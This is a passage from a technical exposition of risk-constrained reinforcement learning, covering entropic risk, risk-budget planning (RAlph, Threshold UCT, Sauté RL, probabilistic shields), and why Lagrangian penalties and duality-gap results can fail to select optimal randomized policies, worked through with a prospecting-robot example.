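Such caution can also keep an agent from completing its task. When Pan and colleagues tested a CVaR-based method on problems where every step has a cost, such as energy, the agent in some cases rarely reached the goal. Constraints on the expected cost worked much better.

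### Entropic risk

Entropic risk takes every episode into account but gives expensive ones exponentially more weight. For a random cost C and a positive parameter β, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)]

As β approaches 0 it becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst case.

Lederer and colleagues show how to turn a limit on entropic risk into a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose that C is a measure of danger at the next step, that a value of c or more may be unsafe, and that the entropic risk is at most b, which is less than c. The quantity exp(β(C − c)) is always positive, and it is at least 1 whenever C reaches c. Its average is therefore at least the probability that C reaches c, which gives

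P(C ≥ c) ≤ exp(−β(c − b))

With β = 1 and a margin c − b of 3, the probability of failure at each step is at most about 0.05. Over 100 such steps, this guarantees only a 0.6 percent chance of staying safe throughout. Raising that guarantee to 95 percent requires a margin of about 7.6. A larger β gives a stronger guarantee for the same margin, but it also raises the entropic risk, which makes the margin harder to achieve.

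Entropic risk is attractive because it works with dynamic programming. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), it is the only nonlinear transformation of the return that does, and it can approximate problems based on CVaR. This advantage applies when entropic risk is the whole objective. In *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) maximize expected return under an entropic constraint. They show that the best policy may then depend on what happened earlier in the episode. To restore dynamic programming, they add a running budget to the state, much as Lu and Yi do for chance constraints.

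When their algorithm learns from scratch, the total shortfall in return and the total constraint violation over K episodes are each guaranteed to grow no faster than K^(3/4), apart from constants. The bound on the average per episode therefore falls as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the degree of risk aversion times the length of the episode. For ten-step episodes, this factor is about 17 when the risk-aversion parameter has a size of 0.1 and about 22,000 when the size is 1.

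## Planning with an explicit risk budget

A planner can treat the threshold δ as a budget and decide how much risk to allow in each situation that might arise. Suppose the prospecting robot's first move is equally likely to take it to firm or loose ground. In either place, it can work cautiously or boldly.

| Ground | Plan | Expected return | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Firm | Bold | 5 | 0.04 |
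| Loose | Cautious | 3 | 0.02 |
| Loose | Bold | 9 | 0.10 |

With δ = 0.05, a robot that applies the limit separately in each place works boldly on firm ground and cautiously on loose ground. Its average return is 4 and its risk is 0.03. A robot that divides the risk budget between the two works cautiously on firm ground and boldly on loose ground. Its average return is 6.5 and its risk is exactly 0.05, because it uses the whole budget where each unit of risk adds the most return.

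A fixed penalty for failure between 25 and 75 would lead to the same plan. Below 25 the robot works boldly in both places, with a risk of 0.07, and above 75 it works cautiously in both. Dividing the budget avoids the search for a penalty and requires only that

current limit ≥ sum over next states of (probability of the state × limit at that state)

Here 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If the rule holds at every step and no state gets a limit below its lowest attainable risk, the total risk stays within δ.

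A budget also gives the policy information that the current state lacks. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that when return is discounted and risk is not, there may be no optimal policy that depends on the current state alone. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner could oscillate in this case. A policy that also observes the remaining budget can act differently on a second visit to the same state.

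### The linear program

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best division of the budget. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step t, has not yet failed, and takes action a. The program is to

maximize Σ γᵗ r(s, a) xₜ(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x₀(s₀, a) = 1

Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₜ(s, a), for every step and every safe state s′

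Σ P(failure | s, a) xₜ(s, a) ≤ δ

with no x below zero. The first constraint puts the robot in its starting state. The second makes the probability of leaving each state equal the probability of arriving there. The third is the risk limit, whose terms add up to ρ(π) because an episode can fail only once. To read off the policy's action probabilities, divide xₜ(s, a) by the total for all actions in s at step t.

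The risk limit adds only one constraint, but the rest of the program grows with the model. A problem with 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 steps has 400,000 variables. The number of states also tends to grow quickly. In a maze where the robot can collect each piece of gold once, the state must record which pieces remain, so each extra piece doubles the number of states. Brázdil and colleagues cite an earlier method that gave formal guarantees by repeatedly solving linear programs over the whole state space, and its largest reported benchmark had 752 states.

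### RAlph: a linear program over a search tree

Brázdil and colleagues' own algorithm, RAlph (from "risk" and "Alpha"), solves a much smaller program at each move. Its structure is based on the game-playing system AlphaZero, which combines a search through possible futures with learned predictions of their outcomes.

Before each move, RAlph grows a tree from the current state, in which each node is a possible history of actions and outcomes. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, which combines the average payoff found so far with a bonus for rarely tried actions. When the simulation reaches a leaf, RAlph adds a node for every possible outcome of every action, which requires the transition probabilities. A learned predictor then estimates the future payoff and risk of each new node and suggests probabilities for its actions.

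After 25 to 100 simulations in the reported experiments, RAlph solves a linear program over the tree alone. The variables are the probabilities of reaching each node and taking each action there. At the edge of the tree, predictions stand in for everything beyond it, and the risk row becomes

Σ (probability of reaching the node × predicted risk from the node) ≤ current limit

where the sum runs over the outermost nodes. RAlph draws an action from the probabilities at the root, plays it, observes the outcome, updates the limit, and discards the branches that did not happen. Then it searches again.

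Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 0.6 and two actions. The risky action earns 1 and fails half the time; otherwise it brings the agent back to the same state. The safe action earns nothing and leads to a harmless end state. Suppose the predictor gives the starting state a future payoff of 1 and a risk of 0.4. It gives the end state a payoff of 0 and a risk of 0.1, which is too high. If x is the probability of taking the risky action, the risk row is

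0.5x × 1 + 0.5x × 0.4 + (1 − x) × 0.1 ≤ 0.6

so x can be at most 5/6. Payoff rises with x, so the agent takes the risky action with probability 5/6.

Suppose the agent has definitely chosen the risky action and survived. Its risk, measured from the start, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r, where r is the risk from here on. To keep the total within 0.6, r must be at most 0.2. The limit falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the agent survived, because the risky action's 0.5 chance of failure still counts toward the total. With the same predictions, the next linear program permits the risky action with a probability of only 1/6.

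In general,

new limit = (old limit − risk from outcomes that did not happen) / probability of the outcome that did

RAlph has to estimate the risk from the other outcomes, and it optimistically uses the lowest risk attainable in each of those branches. This estimate can let the agent use the same risk allowance twice. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, the agent could make either one completely safe, and the limit is 0.05. After either outcome, RAlph counts zero risk from the other and sets the new limit to 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. An agent that uses the full 0.10 in both cases has a total risk of 0.10, twice the original limit.

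The linear program may also have no solution, either because no policy meets the limit or because the predictions overestimate the risk. RAlph then raises the limit to the lowest risk attainable in the tree and solves the program again.

RAlph updates its predictor after each batch of episodes. For each state, it averages the reward that followed each visit, whether a failure occurred, and the action probabilities it used, then moves a table of predictions toward these averages. The search score includes reward but not risk, so risk affects the search only through the predicted action probabilities, which come from programs that respected the risk limit.

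### How RAlph performed

The main test was a set of mazes called Hallway. The robot loses reward with every step, collects gold, and may be destroyed if it enters a trap. Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier planner that also solves a linear program over a search tree but does not learn. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes on the smallest maze, which has 20 states.

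| Limit | RAlph payoff | RAlph risk | RAMCP payoff | RAMCP risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 46.8 | 0.094 | 30.8 | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | 52.4 | 0.196 | 45.1 | 0.193 |

RAlph's payoff rose with the permitted risk, but by diminishing amounts. The first 0.094 of risk added 6.8 to the payoff, and the next 0.102 added 5.6. In another small maze, with a risk limit of zero, the direct route to the gold passed a trap that a random sideways slip could push the robot into. After some parameter tuning, RAlph learned to keep the robot circling on safe squares until a slip carried it past the trap.

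The largest maze measures only five by five squares but has 6,553,600 states. With a risk limit of 0.1, RAlph achieved a return of 1,311 at a measured risk of 0.062, after about 14 minutes of training. RAMCP ran out of time. Without a limit, RAlph's return was lower, at 1,276, with a risk of 0.110. Removing a limit can't lower the best attainable return, so RAlph did not find the best policy in the unlimited run. Brázdil and colleagues observe that a tight limit restricts the search to a much smaller part of the state space, which can speed up learning when the risky paths aren't worth taking.

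In the random walk, an agent gambles with a small amount of wealth and fails if it loses everything. With 50 wealth levels and a 5 percent limit on the probability of failure, RAMCP failed in 23.4 percent of episodes and RAlph in 3.5 percent. RAlph also earned more (23.3 against 17.8) by betting safely when poor and boldly when rich. RAMCP did even worse in a maze of 1,136 states, where it failed in about 65 percent of episodes under a 10 percent limit. Running five times as many simulations per move lowered its failure rate only to 41 percent.

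RAlph's measured risk stayed within the limit in all of these tests, but this is not guaranteed. A linear program over the full model returns a policy that is optimal and within the limit. RAlph guarantees neither, because it searches only part of the tree and constrains the predicted risk. If the predictor estimates the risk beyond a node as 0.01 when it is really 0.05, RAlph will plan with the lower figure. Brázdil and colleagues recommend the older full-model method where guarantees matter most, and RAlph where the problem is too large for that method.

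### Threshold UCT: storing the whole trade-off

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) traces the failures of earlier planners to two causes. First, RAMCP updates its limit incorrectly, so the expected limit can rise from one step to the next until the planner in effect ignores the constraint. Second, the search collects too little information about the trade-off between payoff and risk. RAMCP considers only payoff while it builds its search tree. CC-POMCP searches with a Lagrange multiplier and, until the multiplier settles, explores policies that are too cautious or too risky.

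Their algorithm stores a curve at each node, which gives the highest return attainable for each level of expected cost. Where failure costs 1 and ends the episode, expected cost is the risk. On the firm ground in the example above, the curve runs from a return of 4 at zero risk to 5 at a risk of 0.04. On the loose ground, it runs from 3 at 0.02 to 9 at 0.10. To get the curve for the first move, the algorithm averages the two, taking the steepest pieces first:

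- With caution in both places, the risk is 0.01 and the return is 3.5.
- Boldness on loose ground brings them to 0.05 and 6.5.
- Boldness on firm ground as well brings them to 0.07 and 7.

The curve therefore shows how to divide the budget for every limit. At a limit of 0.05, firm ground gets 0 and loose ground gets 0.10. At a limit of 0.03, loose ground gets 0.06, which is halfway between its two plans, so the robot there picks one at random with equal probability. Its limit then becomes 0.10 if it picks the bold plan and 0.02 if it picks the cautious one.

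Each outcome receives the share that the curve assigned to it, so the same part of the risk budget can't be used twice, as RAlph's optimistic estimate allows. If the limit is higher than any useful plan needs, the algorithm spreads the surplus over the possible outcomes, in case its cost estimates are too low. If no plan meets the limit, the algorithm assigns the whole shortfall to the outcome that occurred.

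Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, then with enough simulations per move, Threshold UCT's expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than any chosen margin. The theorem doesn't specify how many simulations are enough, and it gives no guarantee about the return. Threshold UCT doesn't use a learned predictor, so the guarantee would not automatically apply to a version that did.

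The experiments used mazes such as Hallway, with up to about 10¹⁷ states, and a model of midtown Manhattan with about 10²¹ states. In Manhattan, a vehicle chooses which maintenance requests to accept, and a late arrival incurs a penalty of 0.1. Kurečka and colleagues ran each planner 300 times on each of about 4,000 configurations. On the large environments with limits above zero, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80 to 100 percent of configurations, while RAMCP met it in at most half. CC-POMCP met the limit at least as often as Threshold UCT in these environments, but it rejected almost all the requests in Manhattan and its payoff was as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's.

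In Manhattan, Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74 percent of configurations. All configurations passed a weaker test, which requires only statistical evidence that the true cost is no more than 0.05 above the limit. With a limit of 0.05, that test would accept a planner with nearly twice the permitted cost.

Computing with curves is slower. In the small mazes, Threshold UCT completed about 320 simulations per move in the time RAMCP completed 2,600, but it still chose better moves.

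### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The remaining budget can also become part of the state, as in Lu and Yi's method, and a standard learning algorithm can then handle it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent a budget d for total damage and add the unspent part, z, to the state. After each step,

z′ = (z − damage) / γ

where the division by γ offsets discounting. If z falls below zero, the agent pays a fixed penalty at every step. With an infinite penalty, any policy whose total cost is finite stays within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty must be finite, and its size still matters. On a double-pendulum task, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that overran the budget, while values of 10,000 or more produced new overruns, which Sootla and colleagues put down to numerical problems.

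On that task, the policy performed worse without the extra state variable, because it had no information about the remaining budget and left much of it unused. The variable also lets one policy serve users with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40, 60 and 80 by changing only the starting value of z. The policy stayed within all three budgets.

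This budget measures damage rather than probability. If failure counts as 1 and nothing is discounted, a budget below 1 forbids every failure and a budget of 1 permits a policy that always fails, so no budget corresponds to a 5 percent chance of failure. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with an expected-cost limit of 0.5, where the best policy takes each of two actions half the time. Sauté RL cannot find this policy because one of the actions leads to a path that costs more than 0.5.

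Subtracting damage from a budget for expected cost also doesn't help. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) notes that this works when outcomes are certain but not when they are random. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05 and faces a series of ledges, each with a 0.02 chance of a fall. If it crosses the first ledge safely, it has suffered no damage, so the budget stays at 0.05 and allows the robot to cross the next one. Over ten ledges, the chance of a fall reaches 18 percent. RAlph's formula lowers the limit to 0.031 after the first ledge and to 0.011 after the second, which rules out a third.

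Brahmanage and Kumar update a different quantity when outcomes are random and forbid any action whose lowest attainable future cost exceeds that quantity. Their method learns from recorded data, so it suits settings where trial and error cannot be used, such as steering ships through the Singapore Strait.

The shield that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall built follows the budget rule most directly. Each state has a safety level, the highest risk the agent may still take. With every action, the agent also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. The shield requires that these next levels average no more than the current one, and that no level be lower than a computed upper bound on the least risk attainable from that state. In the example with two kinds of ground, the agent could learn to choose levels of 0 on firm ground and 0.10 on loose ground.

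Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and its safety level then respects the limit, even during training, and that the shield does not exclude the best safe policy if the bounds are exact. They calculate the bounds with repeated one-step updates, which avoids solving a linear program over the full model. In tests with limits from 0.001 to 0.05, the shielded learner stayed safe throughout and earned more overall than either constrained policy optimization or a Lagrangian version of PPO. The largest test was a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. The guarantee requires knowing the part of the model that determines safety, which for Pacman included the ghost's movements but not the positions of the coins.

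*ProSh* drops that requirement and learns the least attainable cost from experience. If the agent's proposed behavior would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget. The guarantee is weaker because the bound on expected cost depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate, and the proof that shielding preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

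*RECREG* (2026) divides its risk budget among the time steps. The learner may take an action at step t only if a backup policy could take over afterward with a risk of failure below an allowance εₜ. The total risk is then less than the sum of the allowances. For 500 decisions and a limit of 0.05, equal allowances would be 0.0001 each. The bound on total risk is conservative because each allowance covers the whole rest of the episode, so the sum counts the risk of later steps repeatedly.

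### A limit at the start or in every state

The robot accepts a risk of 0.10 on loose ground, although its overall limit is 0.05. Dividing the budget this way earns more return, but one objection is that it can permit almost anything in an unlikely branch. Suppose a storm strikes in one outing in a hundred, and the robot's risk is 0.04 in all the others. The risk allowed during a storm is then (0.05 − 0.99 × 0.04)/0.01 = 1.04. Since this exceeds 1, the robot could drive into the ravine in every storm and still meet the limit set at the start.

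*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates the point with a lottery. A person wants to limit how often they will be broke, and an ordinary life without a win leaves part of the limit unused. Dividing that unused part by the tiny probability of winning gives a winner an enormous allowance for being broke. The best policy for a winner is then to squander everything, since going broke after a win hardly affects the average.

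The limit can also become too strict. Chong and colleagues analyze a 1996 example by Moshe Haviv in which the expected frequency of visits to bad states may not exceed 0.125. With probability one half, the system enters a branch where that frequency is 0.2 whatever the decision-maker does. In the other branch, the decision-maker has a choice, and the more rewarding option has a frequency of 0.1. The constraint forbids this option, even though 0.1 is below the limit, because the average over both branches would be 0.15. The first branch contributes 0.1 to that average, so the frequency in the second can be at most 0.05.

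Haviv objected that a branch that can no longer happen should not affect the decision. He proposed requiring every realized course of events to meet the limit, but no policy can do so in his own example, because the unlucky branch always exceeds it. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the risk that a decision can influence, which allows the more rewarding option. This answers Haviv's objection but changes what the user is guaranteed, since the overall frequency of failure is now 0.15. Someone who is responsible for a fleet of robots and cares how many are lost will want the limit applied at the start, while someone who has to approve each robot's next move in a storm will want a limit that applies at that moment.

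Limiting the failure probability in every state is often infeasible too. A robot already sliding toward the ravine may have no action with a risk below 0.05. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) therefore seek a policy that takes the best-performing safe action where one exists and the least unsafe action elsewhere. They also want the policy to be deterministic, because that makes it easier to explain.

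They show that learning can then cycle between policies. In their example, the agent can go left, which saves time, or right, which is safer, and it sometimes returns to the same choice. The risk limit is 0.85. Going left once and right from then on has a risk of 0.82, so left looks acceptable and the learner switches to it. But the agent now goes left every time, which has a risk of 0.89, so the learner switches back to right, and left looks acceptable again.

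A limit of 0.85 is unrealistic, but the same loop can occur with a limit of 0.05. Suppose a robot that takes a shortcut has a 0.03 chance of falling and a 0.5 chance of returning to its starting point, while a robot that takes a detour has a 0.01 chance of falling and otherwise reaches the goal. Taking the shortcut once and then the detour if needed has a risk of 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. Always taking the shortcut has a risk of 0.06, which exceeds the limit.

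Lee and colleagues prevent this loop with recursive constraints. They calculate the probability of failure within one step, then two, then three, and permanently exclude any action that exceeds the limit at any stage. The shortcut's failure probabilities are 0.03, 0.045 and 0.0525, so the third stage excludes it and the robot settles on the detour. Since the set of permitted actions can only shrink, it must eventually stop changing. On a larger grid with a cliff, ordinary dynamic programming kept switching between policies for a wide range of limits around 0.8, and it classified some unsafe policies as safe. The recursive version stopped switching and showed no violations.

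Permanently excluding an action can reduce return more than safety requires. A robot that tracked its remaining risk budget could take the shortcut, take it again if it came back, and use the detour only if it came back a second time. Its risk would be 0.0475 at the start and lower each time it came back, so it would stay within the limit of 0.05 at every choice. Its policy would still be deterministic, but the operator would have to accept that the robot does different things in the same place.

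## Is there a penalty weight for every threshold?

If some penalty for failure always led to the best policy within the limit, users could specify either a penalty or a limit, whichever was easier, and an algorithm could convert one into the other. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to support this, and concludes that weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs. But *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task for which no choice of weights leads a learner to the best policy. The results are compatible because the theorem concerns the highest attainable return, while the counterexample concerns the policy that attains it.

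### Why no penalty selects the middle route

With a penalty of c for failure, the short route past the ravine scores 10 − 0.10c, the middle route 7.5 − 0.05c and the long route 6 − 0.01c. The middle route outscores the short one only if c is above 50, and it outscores the long one only if c is below 37.5. No penalty meets both conditions. The short route scores highest when c is below 44.4, and the long route does when c is above 44.4. At 44.4 they tie with a score of 5.56, while the middle route scores 5.28.

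But the middle route is the best single route for every limit from 0.05 up to just under 0.10. For limits from 0.01 up to just under 0.05, the best single route is the long one, and any penalty above 44.4 selects it. So only some limits have a matching penalty.

A robot that may choose its route at random can get a higher expected return than it would from the middle route. If it takes the short route with probability 4/9 and the long route otherwise, its risk is 4/9 × 0.10 + 5/9 × 0.01 = 0.05, exactly the limit. Its expected return is 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 6 ≈ 7.78, compared with 7.5 for the middle route.

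A rubber band stretched around the routes' points on the plot of return against risk would enclose their convex hull, which contains every combination of risk and return that the robot can get by mixing routes. A penalty of c selects the first point touched by a line of slope c lowered from above. A steep line touches the long route first, and a shallow one touches the short route first. At a slope of 44.4, the line touches both points and the edge between them. The middle route's point is 0.28 below that edge, so no line lowered from above can reach it. If the middle route earned 8 instead of 7.5, its point would lie above the edge, and any penalty between 40 and 50 would select it.

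A penalty that applies only to excess risk can make the middle route score highest. At 60 per unit of risk above 0.05, the short route scores 7, the middle route 7.5 and the long route 6. But this penalty depends on how far the policy's risk exceeds 0.05, not on the number of failures. The designer can't work out that excess from whether a single outing ends in the ravine, and so can't build the penalty into the reward for that outing.

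*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) illustrates mixing with a driver who may fail at most 1 percent of the time. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5 percent chance of failure, and path B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5 percent chance. Without randomizing, the driver must take A. Choosing between the paths with a fair coin flip at the start lowers the expected cost to 15, with a failure probability of exactly 1 percent.

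The duality gap is the amount by which the minimum of the dual function exceeds the best attainable return. For the three routes, that minimum is 7.78, and the gap is 0.28 if the robot must commit to one route. Ono and colleagues also prove that the gain from mixing policies always equals this gap. A mix of two policies is enough with one constraint, and at most K + 1 are needed with K constraints.

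*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato et al., 2023) gives an algorithm for finding the two policies when the system's model is known. The algorithm starts with one penalty that is too low and one that is too high. It repeatedly tests the midpoint, which replaces the low penalty if it is also too low and the high penalty if it is also too high. It then mixes the policies for the two final penalties in the proportion that meets the limit exactly. Each halving of the interval also halves the bound on the lost return. If the search starts with penalties of 20 and 100, the loss after ten halvings is at most about 0.02.

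### The zero-duality-gap theorem

Paternain and colleagues study tasks that continue forever, with discounted rewards and one or more requirements on other discounted sums. They prove that the duality gap is zero if all rewards are bounded, the learner can choose any probability distribution over actions in each state, and some policy meets every requirement by a positive margin. For a risk limit, the last condition means that the lowest attainable risk is strictly below δ.

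Return is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities, because changing the probabilities in one state changes how often the robot reaches all the others. The proof therefore represents a policy by the discounted frequencies of its state-action pairs, much as the linear program for dividing a risk budget does. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies.

For any two policies and any choice of weights, there is a single randomized policy whose visit frequencies are the weighted average of theirs. In a state that both policies reach, it mixes their actions according to how often each gets there. In a state that only one reaches, it does what that policy does. Its return and cost are therefore averages of theirs with the same weights.

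It follows that, between any two points, a graph of the best return against the limit never falls below the straight line joining them. If the robot can earn 6 at a limit of 0.01 and 10 at a limit of 0.10, it can earn at least 7.78 at a limit of 0.05. At any point on such a graph, a straight line can touch the curve without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the penalty weight. With this weight, no policy scores higher than the best one that meets the limit. The weight is finite because some policy's risk is strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. If the best return rose with the square root of the permitted risk, the curve would be vertical at zero, and no finite penalty would make zero risk the best choice.

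The theorem doesn't strictly cover the probability of ever failing, because it uses discounted sums, which undercount late failures. Schmid and colleagues cover this case for episodes of fixed length. They prove that, with the extra bit that records a first failure, the duality gap is zero for mixtures of deterministic policies. They warn that it may not be zero for deterministic policies alone, as in the example of the three routes.

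Neural networks can't represent every randomized policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the effect of an approximation. Let ε be the largest total error in the action probabilities at any state. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the optimal dual value falls by at most

(1 + λ) × ε / (1 − γ)

where λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. With λ = 20, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 21, when the highest conceivable return is 100. Reducing ε to 0.001 reduces it to 2.1.

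Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. This matters when the best policy is a mixture, because a bell curve over headings can't put 4/9 of its probability on the short route and 5/9 on the long one.

In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter path uses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 percent probability. When an exact planner found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to treat groups of neighboring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

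### The right price leaves a tie

Even with the right penalty, a learner may not find the right policy. At a penalty of 44.4, the short route, the long route and every mixture of the two have the same score. A learner that maximizes the score may therefore settle on the short route, which exceeds the limit, or on the long one, instead of the 4/9 mixture. Changing the penalty slightly doesn't help, since the short route scores highest at 44.3 and the long route scores highest at 44.5.

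Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is a general problem. At the optimal multiplier, the best constrained policies always maximize the Lagrangian, but other policies may maximize it too. For any fixed multiplier, as for any weighted objective of this kind, some deterministic policy is optimal. So when the constrained problem can be solved only by a randomized policy, that policy must tie with a deterministic one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common.

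Their example is a monitoring task with three locations, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, the agent must move to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R₀. The agent can reach this maximum by choosing between its two options with equal probability at every step. At R₀, it can move to R₁ or R₂, and at either of those it can stay or return to R₀. If the agent is equally likely to be in each location now, its chance of being in R₀ at the next step is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓, and the same calculation gives ⅓ for R₁ and R₂. Over time, it spends a third of its steps in each location.

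We can replace the requirements with weights. The agent then earns a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every second step.
- If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in that location forever.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns 1 per step, including one that never visits R₂.

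If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the location with the lower weight. The coin-flipping policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, but every other policy is then optimal too, so the correct multipliers don't determine what the agent should do.

### Why the multiplier keeps cycling

A Lagrangian method does not converge in such a problem. The prospecting robot's multiplier keeps cycling even if the robot learns the best route for each multiplier instantly and measures risk perfectly. Suppose the multiplier is 45 and the step size is 100. The robot takes the long route, whose risk is 0.04 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 4 to 41. It then takes the short route, whose risk is 0.05 above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 5 to 46. The multiplier then moves through 42, 47, 43, 48, 44 and 49 before returning to 45.

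In each cycle of nine updates, the robot takes the short route four times and the long route five times. Its average risk is 0.05 and its average return is 7.78, the same as in the best mixture. But no single policy in the cycle has these values. If training stops at a random update, the final policy has a risk of 0.10 with probability 4/9.

Slow learning makes the multiplier overshoot, but it is not why the robot switches between the two routes here. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 44.4, and the robot would still switch.

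Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in the monitoring task. The agent always left R₁ when the multiplier for R₁ was below 1, and always stayed when that multiplier was above 1 and larger than the other one. The agent never spent exactly a third of its time in R₁ between two updates, but its average over all updates was a third. With a standard method that improves the policy gradually, the policy lagged behind the multiplier, which made the violations larger. The multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000.

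One way to recover the best policy is to save every policy from training and draw one at random for each use. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that saving them all takes a lot of memory and that any one of them may seriously violate the limit.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose keeping the switching as part of the deployed system. They train one policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs. During training, the algorithm samples values for the multipliers instead of following the update rule, and the policy learns the best behavior for the rewards weighted by each set of values.

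The update rule runs in deployment. The multipliers start at zero, and the rule adjusts them each time the agent has taken a fixed number of steps. Each multiplier records how far the agent is behind on one requirement. Because the policy has already learned what to do at each value, its behavior changes as soon as the multipliers do.

The method was tested in a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

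The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, that rewards are bounded, and that the measurements between updates are unbiased. The agent must also follow an optimal policy for each multiplier. Under these conditions, the long-run averages along the agent's actual path meet the requirements with probability one. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest amount by which any step can deviate from a requirement. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the expected loss in reward averages at most 0.005 per step.

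The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy at any particular update is good, so the operator can't turn off the updates and keep the latest policy. It also gives no guarantee over a fixed period, because an agent may neglect a region for some time and make up for it later.

Failures that end an episode are harder to offset. The prospecting robot could use this method only over a long series of outings, with a replacement after every fall. If the multiplier changed after each outing, a fall would raise it by 0.95η and a safe return would lower it by 0.05η, so 19 safe outings would offset one fall. The robot would take more risk after a run of safe outings and less after a fall, although the ravine was just as dangerous throughout. The long-run rate of falls would meet the limit, but the method would rely on repeated falls to make the robot cautious again.

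*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to many agents that share a limit. In its simulated power grid, buildings with batteries and solar panels must keep average consumption below 27 percent of peak demand while eventually meeting all their own demand. Each building has its own copy of the multiplier and averages it with its neighbors' copies. With seven buildings, the cost was less than 0.2 percent higher than with a single multiplier and perfect information. The method also ran with 1,000 agents.

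They also trained policies with 414 fixed pairs of weights, and only seven pairs gave feasible behavior. This shows how hard it can be to find suitable weights by trial and error, but it is weaker evidence that suitable weights may not exist, since seven pairs worked.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' bound on constraint violations assumes that each agent's consumption changes gradually with the multiplier. In the three-route example, the robot's risk instead jumps from 0.10 to 0.01 as the multiplier passes 44.4. They argue that neural networks naturally respond smoothly to their inputs. But where the best policy changes abruptly, a smooth network can only approximate it, and the bound does not apply to the ideal policies that the original method was designed to switch between.

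### Rewarding randomness to break the tie

Another remedy is to remove the tie, which Lu and colleagues do by adding a small bonus for randomness to the return. The bonus is a constant τ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the multiplier.

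For a single choice among the three routes, the best policy gives each route a probability proportional to

exp((return − λ × risk) / τ)

With τ = 0.1 and λ = 44.7, the robot takes the short route 43 percent of the time, the middle route 3 percent and the long route 54 percent. Its risk is 0.05 and its return is 7.77, just under the 7.78 of the best mixture. Raising τ to 1 makes the choice more even and, at the same risk, lowers the return to 7.70. The bonus therefore lowers the return slightly but produces a policy that the operator can save and use without further updates.

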